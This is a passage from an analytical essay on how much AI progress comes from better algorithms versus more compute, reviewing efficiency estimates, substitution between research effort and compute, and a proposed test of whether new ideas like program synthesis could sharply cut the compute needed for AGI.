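In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that measured how well language models predicted text. They fitted a formula relating these results to each model's size, training data and date. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year. Growth in computing power contributed more than these efficiency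 gains to the models' improvement over the period.

Anson Ho has since written in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this estimate rests on the false assumption that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

A simpler approach is to find models of similar ability and see how much less compute the later ones used. This can give absurd answers when there are few models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year. Ho's best guess is now about tenfold per year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

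The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates progress of 16-fold to 60-fold a year by fitting trend lines to the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. A commenter on LessWrong objected that most of this result came from a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like rapid progress beside them.

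### Gains that appear only at large scale

These estimates all depend on which models laboratories happened to release. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead. They took a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their effects overlapped. All the tested changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, while multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7-fold.

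Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total gain to about 76-fold. The rate that Ho and colleagues found implies a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. On an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and on a harder one it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage grew because its errors fell faster as compute increased. Suppose the old method's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is compute, and the new method's falls in proportion to C^(−b). The new method's gain in efficiency is then proportional to

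```
C^(1 − a/b)
```

If b is 25 percent larger than a, the exponent is 0.2, and each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.5. If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The improvements to the transformer after 2017 gave about the same gain at every scale, because a transformer without them improved with compute at almost the same rate.

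Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their estimate of the 2023 level based on the trend among notable models. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to early transformers produced a 352-fold gain. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more training data produced a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else produced a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold per year. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally, the architecture change and the 2022 correction account for 88 percent of the total.

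The finding shows that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older model is the baseline. If researchers had adopted the transformer and then invented nothing for ten years while laboratories kept buying hardware, efficiency would have risen every year relative to LSTMs but not relative to the first transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each word. As these models get larger, their efficiency rises by 63 percent per year relative to an LSTM but stays at about twice that of an ordinary transformer.

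Both sides of the dispute over ideas and compute can use these results. One change of architecture accounts for 72 percent of the measured gain, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures, which is close to what Chollet and Knoop believe. But the same change would have produced a much smaller gain on a small computer, and might even have gone unnoticed, since a method that scales well can look unremarkable in a small test. Ndea could overlook a good method of its own for this reason. It could also overrate a method that does well on sequences of 20 items but loses its advantage on longer ones.

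The study extrapolates from small LSTM experiments. Epoch AI points out that they used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the largest gains are supposed to appear. The study also stops in 2023, so it leaves out the reasoning models that did much better on ARC-AGI. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a follow-up, estimates progress at about 1.6-fold per year when data and model size stay fixed.

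According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold per year. The table combines that figure with the estimates of efficiency. The last column gives hardware's share of the growth in effective compute, again calculated in logarithms.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Share from more compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | 1.6× | 77% |
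| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 68% |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 61% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 41% |
| MIRI, highest figure | 60× | 28% |

The shares are rough, because the estimates cover different periods and don't all count the same things. It's unclear from them whether compute or efficiency contributed more, since either could account for well over half. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, even the 32 percent that their row leaves for efficiency depended heavily on compute, because most of that gain wouldn't have appeared on small machines.

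### Better data

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce a tenfold gain every year. At that rate, training would have become a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but their designs aren't different enough to explain such a change. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gain.

Some of this improvement comes from larger models. In distillation, a small model is trained on a large one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually include only the small model's training, so they can show a large reduction in compute when much of the computation went into training the larger model. Poetiq and the other ventures that use commercial language models benefit similarly from the computation already used to train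 those models.

Distillation may also explain why models have become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls fivefold to tenfold per year, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that this threefold gain comes mainly from distilling ever better large models into small ones.

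Byrnes also roughly breaks down one well-documented fall in training cost. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, software tuned to the hardware by 2.5, and better data by 8. These are guesses that multiply to the right total, but they show how a 600-fold fall in cost could include only a fivefold gain from what people usually mean by better algorithms.

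It's unclear whether better data should count as an idea, because filtering out bad web pages takes ingenuity, but hiring experts to write examples takes money and generating millions of examples with another model takes compute. A critic of Byrnes's breakdown said that some of the new data would be useless without reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a method that researchers had to invent first.

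### Whether research effort can replace compute

Past rates don't show what would happen if a laboratory had more researchers, or better ones, but no more hardware. That depends on how easily effort can stand in for compute. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights on compute K and research effort L, a standard formula for research output is

```
output = (½ K^r + ½ L^r)^(1/r),   where r = (σ − 1)/σ
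```

Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. The table holds compute at 1 and increases only effort. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but its limit there is the square root of K × L.

| Elasticity | 10 times the effort | 100 times the effort | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra effort can double output without more compute, because researchers run out of machines on which to test their ideas. At an elasticity of 2, careful thought can replace many of the tests. The formula is symmetric in the two inputs, so at 0.5 unlimited compute without extra effort couldn't double output either. A low elasticity would therefore mean that progress needs both inputs, not that compute alone limits it.

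Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of the two. Under that assumption, if companies use much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, then compute and researchers must be easy to substitute for each other.

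In the first version of the analysis, compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent for every 1 percent rise in relative wages, an elasticity of 2.58. The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute, on the grounds that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model. Its elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the model doesn't allow negative values. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

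The versions disagree because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth and the best models grow a hundredfold, an experiment at the scale of the best model costs ten times as much as before. In the first version, a laboratory that buys more compute per employee seems to be replacing people with something cheap, while in the second it is paying more for something that people can't replace.

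Whitfill and Wu find reasons to doubt both versions. Taking the size of the best models into account completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. But the second version has worse data. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption gives every company the same number of possible full-size experiments in every year, even though they wanted to measure the effect of that number. They had only 27 yearly observations in all, and their employee counts include people who do no research.

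Neither version measures the effect of a discovery like the one Ndea hopes to make. In Whitfill and Wu's model, adding researchers speeds up existing research. Such a discovery would instead change how much progress a given amount of research produces, and data from four companies that all worked on deep learning can't show how large that change might be.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured the return to effort more directly in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public challenge to train a small language model to a set accuracy as fast as possible. At the margin, each 1 percent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The same improvement would save $5 million on a $500 million training run if it still worked at that scale, so good ideas are worth most to whoever has the most compute. However, the speedrun can't show which improvements would work on larger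 runs.

Two later economics papers leave the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) studies AI systems that help to improve AI, and lists shortages that could slow them, including shortages of compute for experiments, training and running the systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves it out of its model. As of October 2026, economists had no reliable measurement of the bottleneck, though they could describe it precisely.

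### How laboratories divide their compute

Whitfill and Wu took their one-third ratio from press reports about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* gives the reported figures as $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research, and says it isn't entirely clear what the split means.

Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or 10 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and development. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. By this estimate, OpenAI spent nine times as much on this other work as on final training, while Whitfill and Wu assumed one third as much. An error of the same size in every year wouldn't change their results, which depend only on how the ratios change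 over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was the same in every year.

Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they prepared to go public. Epoch AI found that only a minority of their research and development compute went to final training runs, too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying the leaders hasn't removed small companies' need for experiments, and that large laboratories can copy small ones just as well.

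Experiments take so much compute partly because small tests can mislead researchers. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. This supports Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which useful experiments have to grow with the models. Still, the companies' spending doesn't show how much of that compute they needed. Some experiments may have taught them little, and a company with less hardware might have chosen its tests more carefully.

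According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A lab of Ndea's size can't run as many large experiments, so it needs a method whose value can be demonstrated in small ones.

### Byrnes's case for a method that needs little compute

All these measurements come from deep learning, and another kind of method could depend on compute differently. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that such a method exists and that someone will probably find it within five to 25 years. Byrnes considers this dangerous and doesn't want anyone to look for it.

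Byrnes argues that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout, and that this algorithm gave people language, science and engineering. Its design has to fit in the genome, so it can't be enormously complicated, but neuroscientists still don't know how it works. Byrnes concludes that AI researchers have at least one powerful learning algorithm left to discover.

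Byrnes estimates that a computer version would need about 1,000 times less training compute than the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would put this at around 2 × 10^22. A researcher could manage that with about ten data-centre chips, or perhaps with a single gaming card given enough time. Byrnes expects the method to be about as obscure as probabilistic programming is now until shortly before it surpasses people. Gamalon used probabilistic programming, but Byrnes mentions it only as an example of a niche field and expects the successful method to resemble the brain.

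The claim that an undiscovered algorithm exists is much better supported than the claim about how much compute it would need, which rests on Byrnes's views about what the brain computes. One critic noted that the brain has around 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming graphics card. The objection fails if most connections aren't needed for intelligence, but nobody has shown that either.

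Ryan Greenblatt, who used GPT-4o for program search, accepts that a better method might exist but expects it to arrive gradually. An early version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Its developers would run it on large clusters and combine it with language models long before anyone could train it on a gaming card. During that period, compute would limit progress even though the original advance was an idea. He adds that a simple principle can take years to turn into a working system. The core of a modern language model would fit into a 30-page guide, but researchers took many years to get from those basics to today's models.

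Byrnes replies that early versions would attract little attention, because they would only do things that language models could already do. By the time the method did something impressive, only zero to 30 person-years of work might remain. Greenblatt's account seems more likely to me for any method that developers can combine with a language model, since even a modest improvement would then be visible and worth money. Program synthesis can be combined in this way, as Poetiq's and Symbolica's results show.

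Another objection is that a powerful learning algorithm that needs little compute would be so profitable that someone would have found it already. Byrnes replied in 2025 that the Riemann hypothesis had gone unproved for years despite a million-dollar prize. Claude helped to prove it in November 2026, although Byrnes had expected language models to remain research tools comparable to a search engine. If such an algorithm exists, a large laboratory's models may now be the most likely to discover it, and that search would use a lot of compute.

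Past trends can't rule out a new method. Someone who had measured the efficiency of LSTMs until 2016 could not have predicted the transformer from that data. The trends also don't make a new method likely in any given year, because Gundlach and colleagues found only one architectural change that large between 2012 and 2023. Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, his argument doesn't particularly support symbolic code, since the cortex is a network of neurons.

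## Results that would confirm or count against the claim, and by when

Past trends can't show whether there is a much better method to be found, so settling the dispute requires new results that both sides would accept as evidence. It also requires a more precise claim, because Knoop could be right that "we are idea-constrained for AGI" even if Ndea never succeeds. He repeated that line in ARC Prize's statement on the US government's AI Action Plan and argued that more openness would therefore help.

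### Three separate claims

The case for Ndea and similar ventures combines three claims:

- Program synthesis works, meaning that a search for short programs can produce AI that learns well in many fields.
- Ideas limit AI progress more than computing power does.
- Outsiders will find the missing idea before the large laboratories do.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. AlphaEvolve is program search that made discoveries, but Google DeepMind built it on a large language model. OpenAI's reasoning models are some evidence that one idea can change the pace of progress, but that idea came from a large laboratory. The table shows how some possible results would bear on each claim. In it, "the test" means the one described in the next part.

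| Possible result | Program synthesis works | Ideas are the main limit | Outsiders will be first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndea passes the test | Strong support | Strong support | Strong support |
| A large laboratory passes it with program synthesis | Strong support | Strong support | Counts against |
| A start-up passes it with some other method | Little bearing | Strong support | Strong support |
| Present methods reach AGI with more compute and no new idea | Little bearing | Counts strongly against | Counts strongly against |
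| Ndea closes with nothing to show | Counts slightly against | Almost no bearing | Counts slightly against |

A high score for Ndea on ARC-AGI-2 or ARC-AGI-3 would now have little bearing on any of the claims, because frontier models score near the maximum on both. The relevant evidence would be how much compute and experience Ndea needed to get the score.

### A demanding test

A convincing test would have six conditions:

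1. The developers freeze the system, including its library and any trained guide, before anyone writes the test tasks.
2. People outside the company write the tasks, and some of the tasks are of a kind the developers have never seen.
3. The developers count all the compute, from pretraining and synthetic data to the final search.
4. The system matches the best frontier model with at most a hundredth of the compute.
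5. It does so in several fields besides puzzles, including one with noisy data and no exact way to check an answer.
6. A team with no ties to the company rebuilds the system and finds the same saving.

The order of the first two conditions matters because Chollet and colleagues link frontier models' scores to how well their training covered the subject. New puzzles in an old format aren't enough, since a developer can practise on millions of similar ones. Such practice is much harder if outsiders invent the format after the freeze. The company could publish a digital fingerprint of its files on the day of the freeze so that anyone could later check that they hadn't changed.

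The organisers have to fix the number of tasks in advance, because the compute a solver saves depends on how many tasks it runs. Suppose a frontier model took 10^26 operations to train and uses 10^17 on each task, and a start-up builds a solver around the same model that uses only 10^15 per task. Over a million tasks, the solver reduces total compute, including training, by only 0.1%, because training accounts for nearly all of it. Over a billion tasks it reduces the total by about half, and over a trillion by a factor of 91.

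The test should report both training and running costs. Dividing the training cost among all of a model's customers is reasonable for measuring what the solver costs to run, but a test of whether AI can learn with much less compute has to count the full training cost. In the discussion of MIRI's estimate, one commenter noted that training compute used to be a good measure of cost, but that reasoning models have weakened the connection between training and running costs.

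Limiting run-time spending doesn't solve this problem. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that ARC Prize capped each verification run at $10,000 to keep laboratories from buying a score with brute force. The cap didn't cover training, and it doesn't seem to have lasted. All twelve semi-private runs that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra cost more than $10,000.

The saving has to be large because ordinary progress already brings substantial savings every year. For example, when Astra could keep its reasoning between moves, it used 49 percent fewer tokens on the games it solved both with and without that ability. The idea is useful, but a twofold saving is too small to show that the whole field needed it to progress. Outsiders' estimates of a company's compute can also be off by several times, which could hide a small saving but not a 100-fold one.

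AlexNot, the symbolic system by Case and Danger, is a good test case. It was more than 5,000 times cheaper than a contest entry with a similar score. But if Vakde's small neural network cost 67 cents to run on ARC-AGI-2, as it did on ARC-AGI-1, AlexNot was only about 160 times cheaper than that network for the whole set.

AlexNot therefore seems to meet the 100-fold threshold, but only at a level far below the frontier. The saving might disappear at 95 percent, because harder puzzles need longer programs. Public puzzles don't meet the first condition either, though the version of AlexNot for differential equations is a start toward meeting the fifth.

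A fair test outside puzzles would ask each system to predict results that nobody has measured yet, so that developers couldn't pick a problem whose answer they already knew. For example, the organisers could give each system 50 measurements of a new material and ask it to predict the next 50 before a laboratory takes them.

The ARC Prize verification programme is a partial model for independent checking, since it uses hidden test sets and a panel of outside academics audits the process. But it wouldn't be the right body to judge Ndea, because the two share founders. It also has ties to the other side, through sponsorship by five frontier laboratories. And an auditor can confirm that a system scored 95 percent without replicating the method or learning whether the new idea was responsible.

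### Comparing the idea with more compute

Passing the test would show that an idea can save a lot of compute, but not that it helps more than extra compute would. To find that out, the organisers would also have to run both the existing methods and the new one with a hundred times as much compute. The scores below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Existing methods | Existing methods, 100× compute | New method | New method, 100× compute | Conclusion |
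|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 80% | 90% | Ideas were the main limit |
| 40% | 80% | 45% | 82% | Compute was the main limit |
| 40% | 45% | 42% | 85% | Progress needed both |
| 40% | 80% | 80% | 95% | The idea was worth about as much as 100 times the compute |

The last row shows a saving of exactly 100-fold, where the idea and the hardware help equally. A saving must be at least that large to support the second claim against a hundredfold increase in compute. Some savings grow with scale, as the transformer's did, so the organisers would need to test at least three compute budgets.

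Nobody has a hundred times the compute of today's largest models available. The organisers could start with a hundredth of the frontier budget and increase it to the full amount, or wait until enough compute is available. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take about five years.

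*The Price of Progress* makes a rough version of the comparison using past results. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the test stayed fixed. Extra spending mattered much less for a mathematics test and a software test. Some of the improvement at fixed cost came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins rather than from ideas.

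Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!*, propose a similar standard for guided program search. They argue that if it is a real breakthrough, refining it should eventually cut the compute needed for the same result by orders of magnitude. If accuracy grows only with the logarithm of search time, search is just another way to use compute, and developers might do as well by training for longer.

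Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points to a score, so going from 60 to 90 percent takes 1,000 times as much compute. A method that added 20 points per tenfold increase would need about 32 times as much. A method that kept the old slope but started 20 points higher would reach any given score with one-hundredth of the compute. Either change would count as a breakthrough by this standard, but another result on the old curve would not. Hanley and colleagues are working on a way to represent programs inside neural networks, but their experiment only measures how long additions take, so they supply a criterion without evidence that anyone has met it.

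### How long a lead would last

A start-up's lead shrinks as the cost of existing methods falls. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, a 100-fold lead lasts

```
ln 100 / ln r   years
```

which is two years when r is ten. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the actual fall at very roughly fivefold to tenfold a year, the same range as *The Price of Progress*. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

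Other measures give very different results. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that the price of a token halves every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models but shows no clear fall for the most expensive class. Token prices leave out changes in how many tokens a model needs, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a result.

| Measure | Fall per year | Life of a 100-fold lead |
|---|---|---|
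| Cost of a fixed score, high estimate | 10× | 2.0 years |
| Cost of a fixed score, low estimate | 5× | 2.9 years |
| Part of that fall due to better algorithms | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Cost of the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores | 31× | 1.3 years |
| Cost of the lowest range of GPQA-Diamond scores | 1.7× | 8.7 years |
| Token price, cheapest class of models | 1.9× | 7.3 years |

The threefold rate suits a lead measured in computation, because cheaper chips lower the price of each operation but not the number of operations. The 31-fold rate is a warning for anyone hoping to compete near the frontier, where costs have fallen fastest. Epoch AI also says the fall may slow, because very small models may be unable to do some kinds of work and benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained on the outputs of large ones.

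These rates imply a deadline for any promise to cut costs. Suppose Ndea undertook in December 2026 to match that month's best models at a hundredth of their cost. If costs fell tenfold per year, the large laboratories would reach the same cost by December 2028. Ndea would then have a tenfold lead if it succeeded in December 2027, but no lead if it succeeded a year later. If costs fell fivefold per year, the laboratories would catch up in autumn 2029, and if they fell threefold, in early 2031.

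The organisers should compare the system with the best models available on the day of the freeze. Otherwise, if an outside team took a year to rebuild the system, a real 100-fold saving might look only tenfold against the newest models.

### Testing the comparison with 2012

Ndea's comparison of program synthesis in 2025 with deep learning in 2012 also implies a deadline. The comparison would prove right if a system based on program synthesis beat the best neural methods by a wide margin under equal conditions, and large laboratories then replaced some of their methods with it. The end of 2028, almost four years after the launch essay, would be a generous deadline for both.

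The closest parallel so far is reasoning models, which came from a large laboratory. Epoch AI finds that its index of frontier capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. Growing compute may explain part of the difference. Still, the other laboratories adopted the method, as they would have to adopt program synthesis for the parallel to hold. This supports the claim about ideas but counts against the claim about outsiders.

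### How fast laboratories would copy an idea

A large laboratory that could copy the new method wouldn't have to wait for its own costs to fall. The time developers take to catch up with rivals' models gives a rough idea of how long copying might take. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

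Those developers were catching up with rivals who kept most of their methods secret, so a published method might spread faster. But they were all building similar language models. A laboratory that had to replace gradient descent would need new software and expertise, so copying could take longer. If copying took four to 14 months, it would end a start-up's lead before falling costs did in every row of the table except the one for the highest scores. There, the two could take about equally long.

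Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, shows how short an outsider's lead can be. It came close to a perfect score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026, and OpenAI's Astra did the same on the semi-private games in September. There is no sign that OpenAI copied Schema, but a rival that finds its own solution in two months is as much of a problem for a start-up as one that copies.

Fast copying also makes the third claim hard to check. If Ndea published a method and a large laboratory used it a few months later to build a much stronger system, most people would credit the laboratory. A dated paper or a digital fingerprint of the code would settle who had the method first. Keeping the method secret would protect Ndea's lead for longer, but then no independent team could replicate it.

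The large laboratories could also use their own models to look for the missing idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence. So for now outsiders are competing mainly with the laboratories' human researchers, but that could change well before 2028.

### Why success would show more than failure

A success would be much more informative than a failure. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI is insight-limited. They give a particular venture a 10 percent chance of passing the test if it is, which is close to Chollet's estimate for Ndea, and a 0.5 percent chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives

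```
after success:  0.30 × 0.10 / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.005) = 90%
after failure:  0.30 × 0.90 / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.995) = 28%
```

Success triples the probability that AI is insight-limited, and failure lowers it by two percentage points, because failure was likely either way. The probability after success depends heavily on the assumed 0.5 percent chance that a venture would pass even if AI weren't insight-limited. If that chance were 2 percent, perhaps because the test was too easy, success would raise the probability to only 68 percent. The main reason to make the test demanding is to keep that chance low.

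If ten ventures failed independently, the probability that the claim is true would fall from 30 to 14 percent. Real ventures share methods and assumptions, so ten failures would lower it by less.

Success by existing methods could be stronger evidence against the claim. Suppose existing methods passed a test of invention with a hundredfold increase in compute and no new idea. If that was 15 percent likely in a world where progress is limited by insight and 60 percent likely otherwise, the probability that progress is limited by insight would fall from 30 to 10 percent. Sceptics of Ndea can therefore learn more from the next few generations of frontier models than from Ndea's silence.

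### What confirmation would change in forecasts

Some forecasters estimate how much effective compute AGI requires and then predict when laboratories will have that much. A confirmed 100-fold saving would lower the requirement. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the saving equals 2.9 years of growth. If existing methods also become ten times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 50-fold a year and the saving equals only 14 months of growth.

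Until someone finds the missing idea, the insight-limited claim is a reason to move such forecasts later. If AGI can't arrive without that idea, reaching the estimated amount of compute isn't enough, and the date depends on when someone has it. Forecasters who take the claim seriously should therefore allow for both later and earlier dates. A confirmed saving would also mean more organisations could build AGI, since a training run that costs $1 billion with existing methods would cost $10 million.

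### What ARC-AGI-4 might test

ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. These tasks will be hard to score because a computer can check whether an answer is right but can't easily determine whether the idea behind it is new.

One possible test is a game that starts with problems a player can solve slowly using familiar operations, then moves to problems that are practical only for a player who has invented a better operation. The score would measure how useful the invention was by how much it shortened the later solutions. This would test the step of Ndea's plan in which the system adds new pieces to its library. The company has disclosed less about this step than about any other.

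A low score for frontier models when ARC-AGI-4 launches would show that they lack something, but not whether it is an idea or more compute. How the benchmark is eventually beaten should be more informative. According to TBPN Digest, Knoop thinks the first version went unbeaten for five years until AI reasoning appeared, and that models capable of agentic coding beat the second. The claim about ideas would be weakened if models with the same design and much more compute beat ARC-AGI-4, and supported if a small team beat it first with a new method and fully disclosed its compute.

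The launch also offers an easy way to meet the first two conditions of the test. If the foundation keeps the new format secret until then, no system frozen before the launch can have been trained on it. Ndea could publish a fingerprint of its system beforehand and let an outside group run it on the first day, alongside that month's frontier models. Ndea's founders also lead the foundation, so the group would need to confirm that nobody at the company had seen the tasks.
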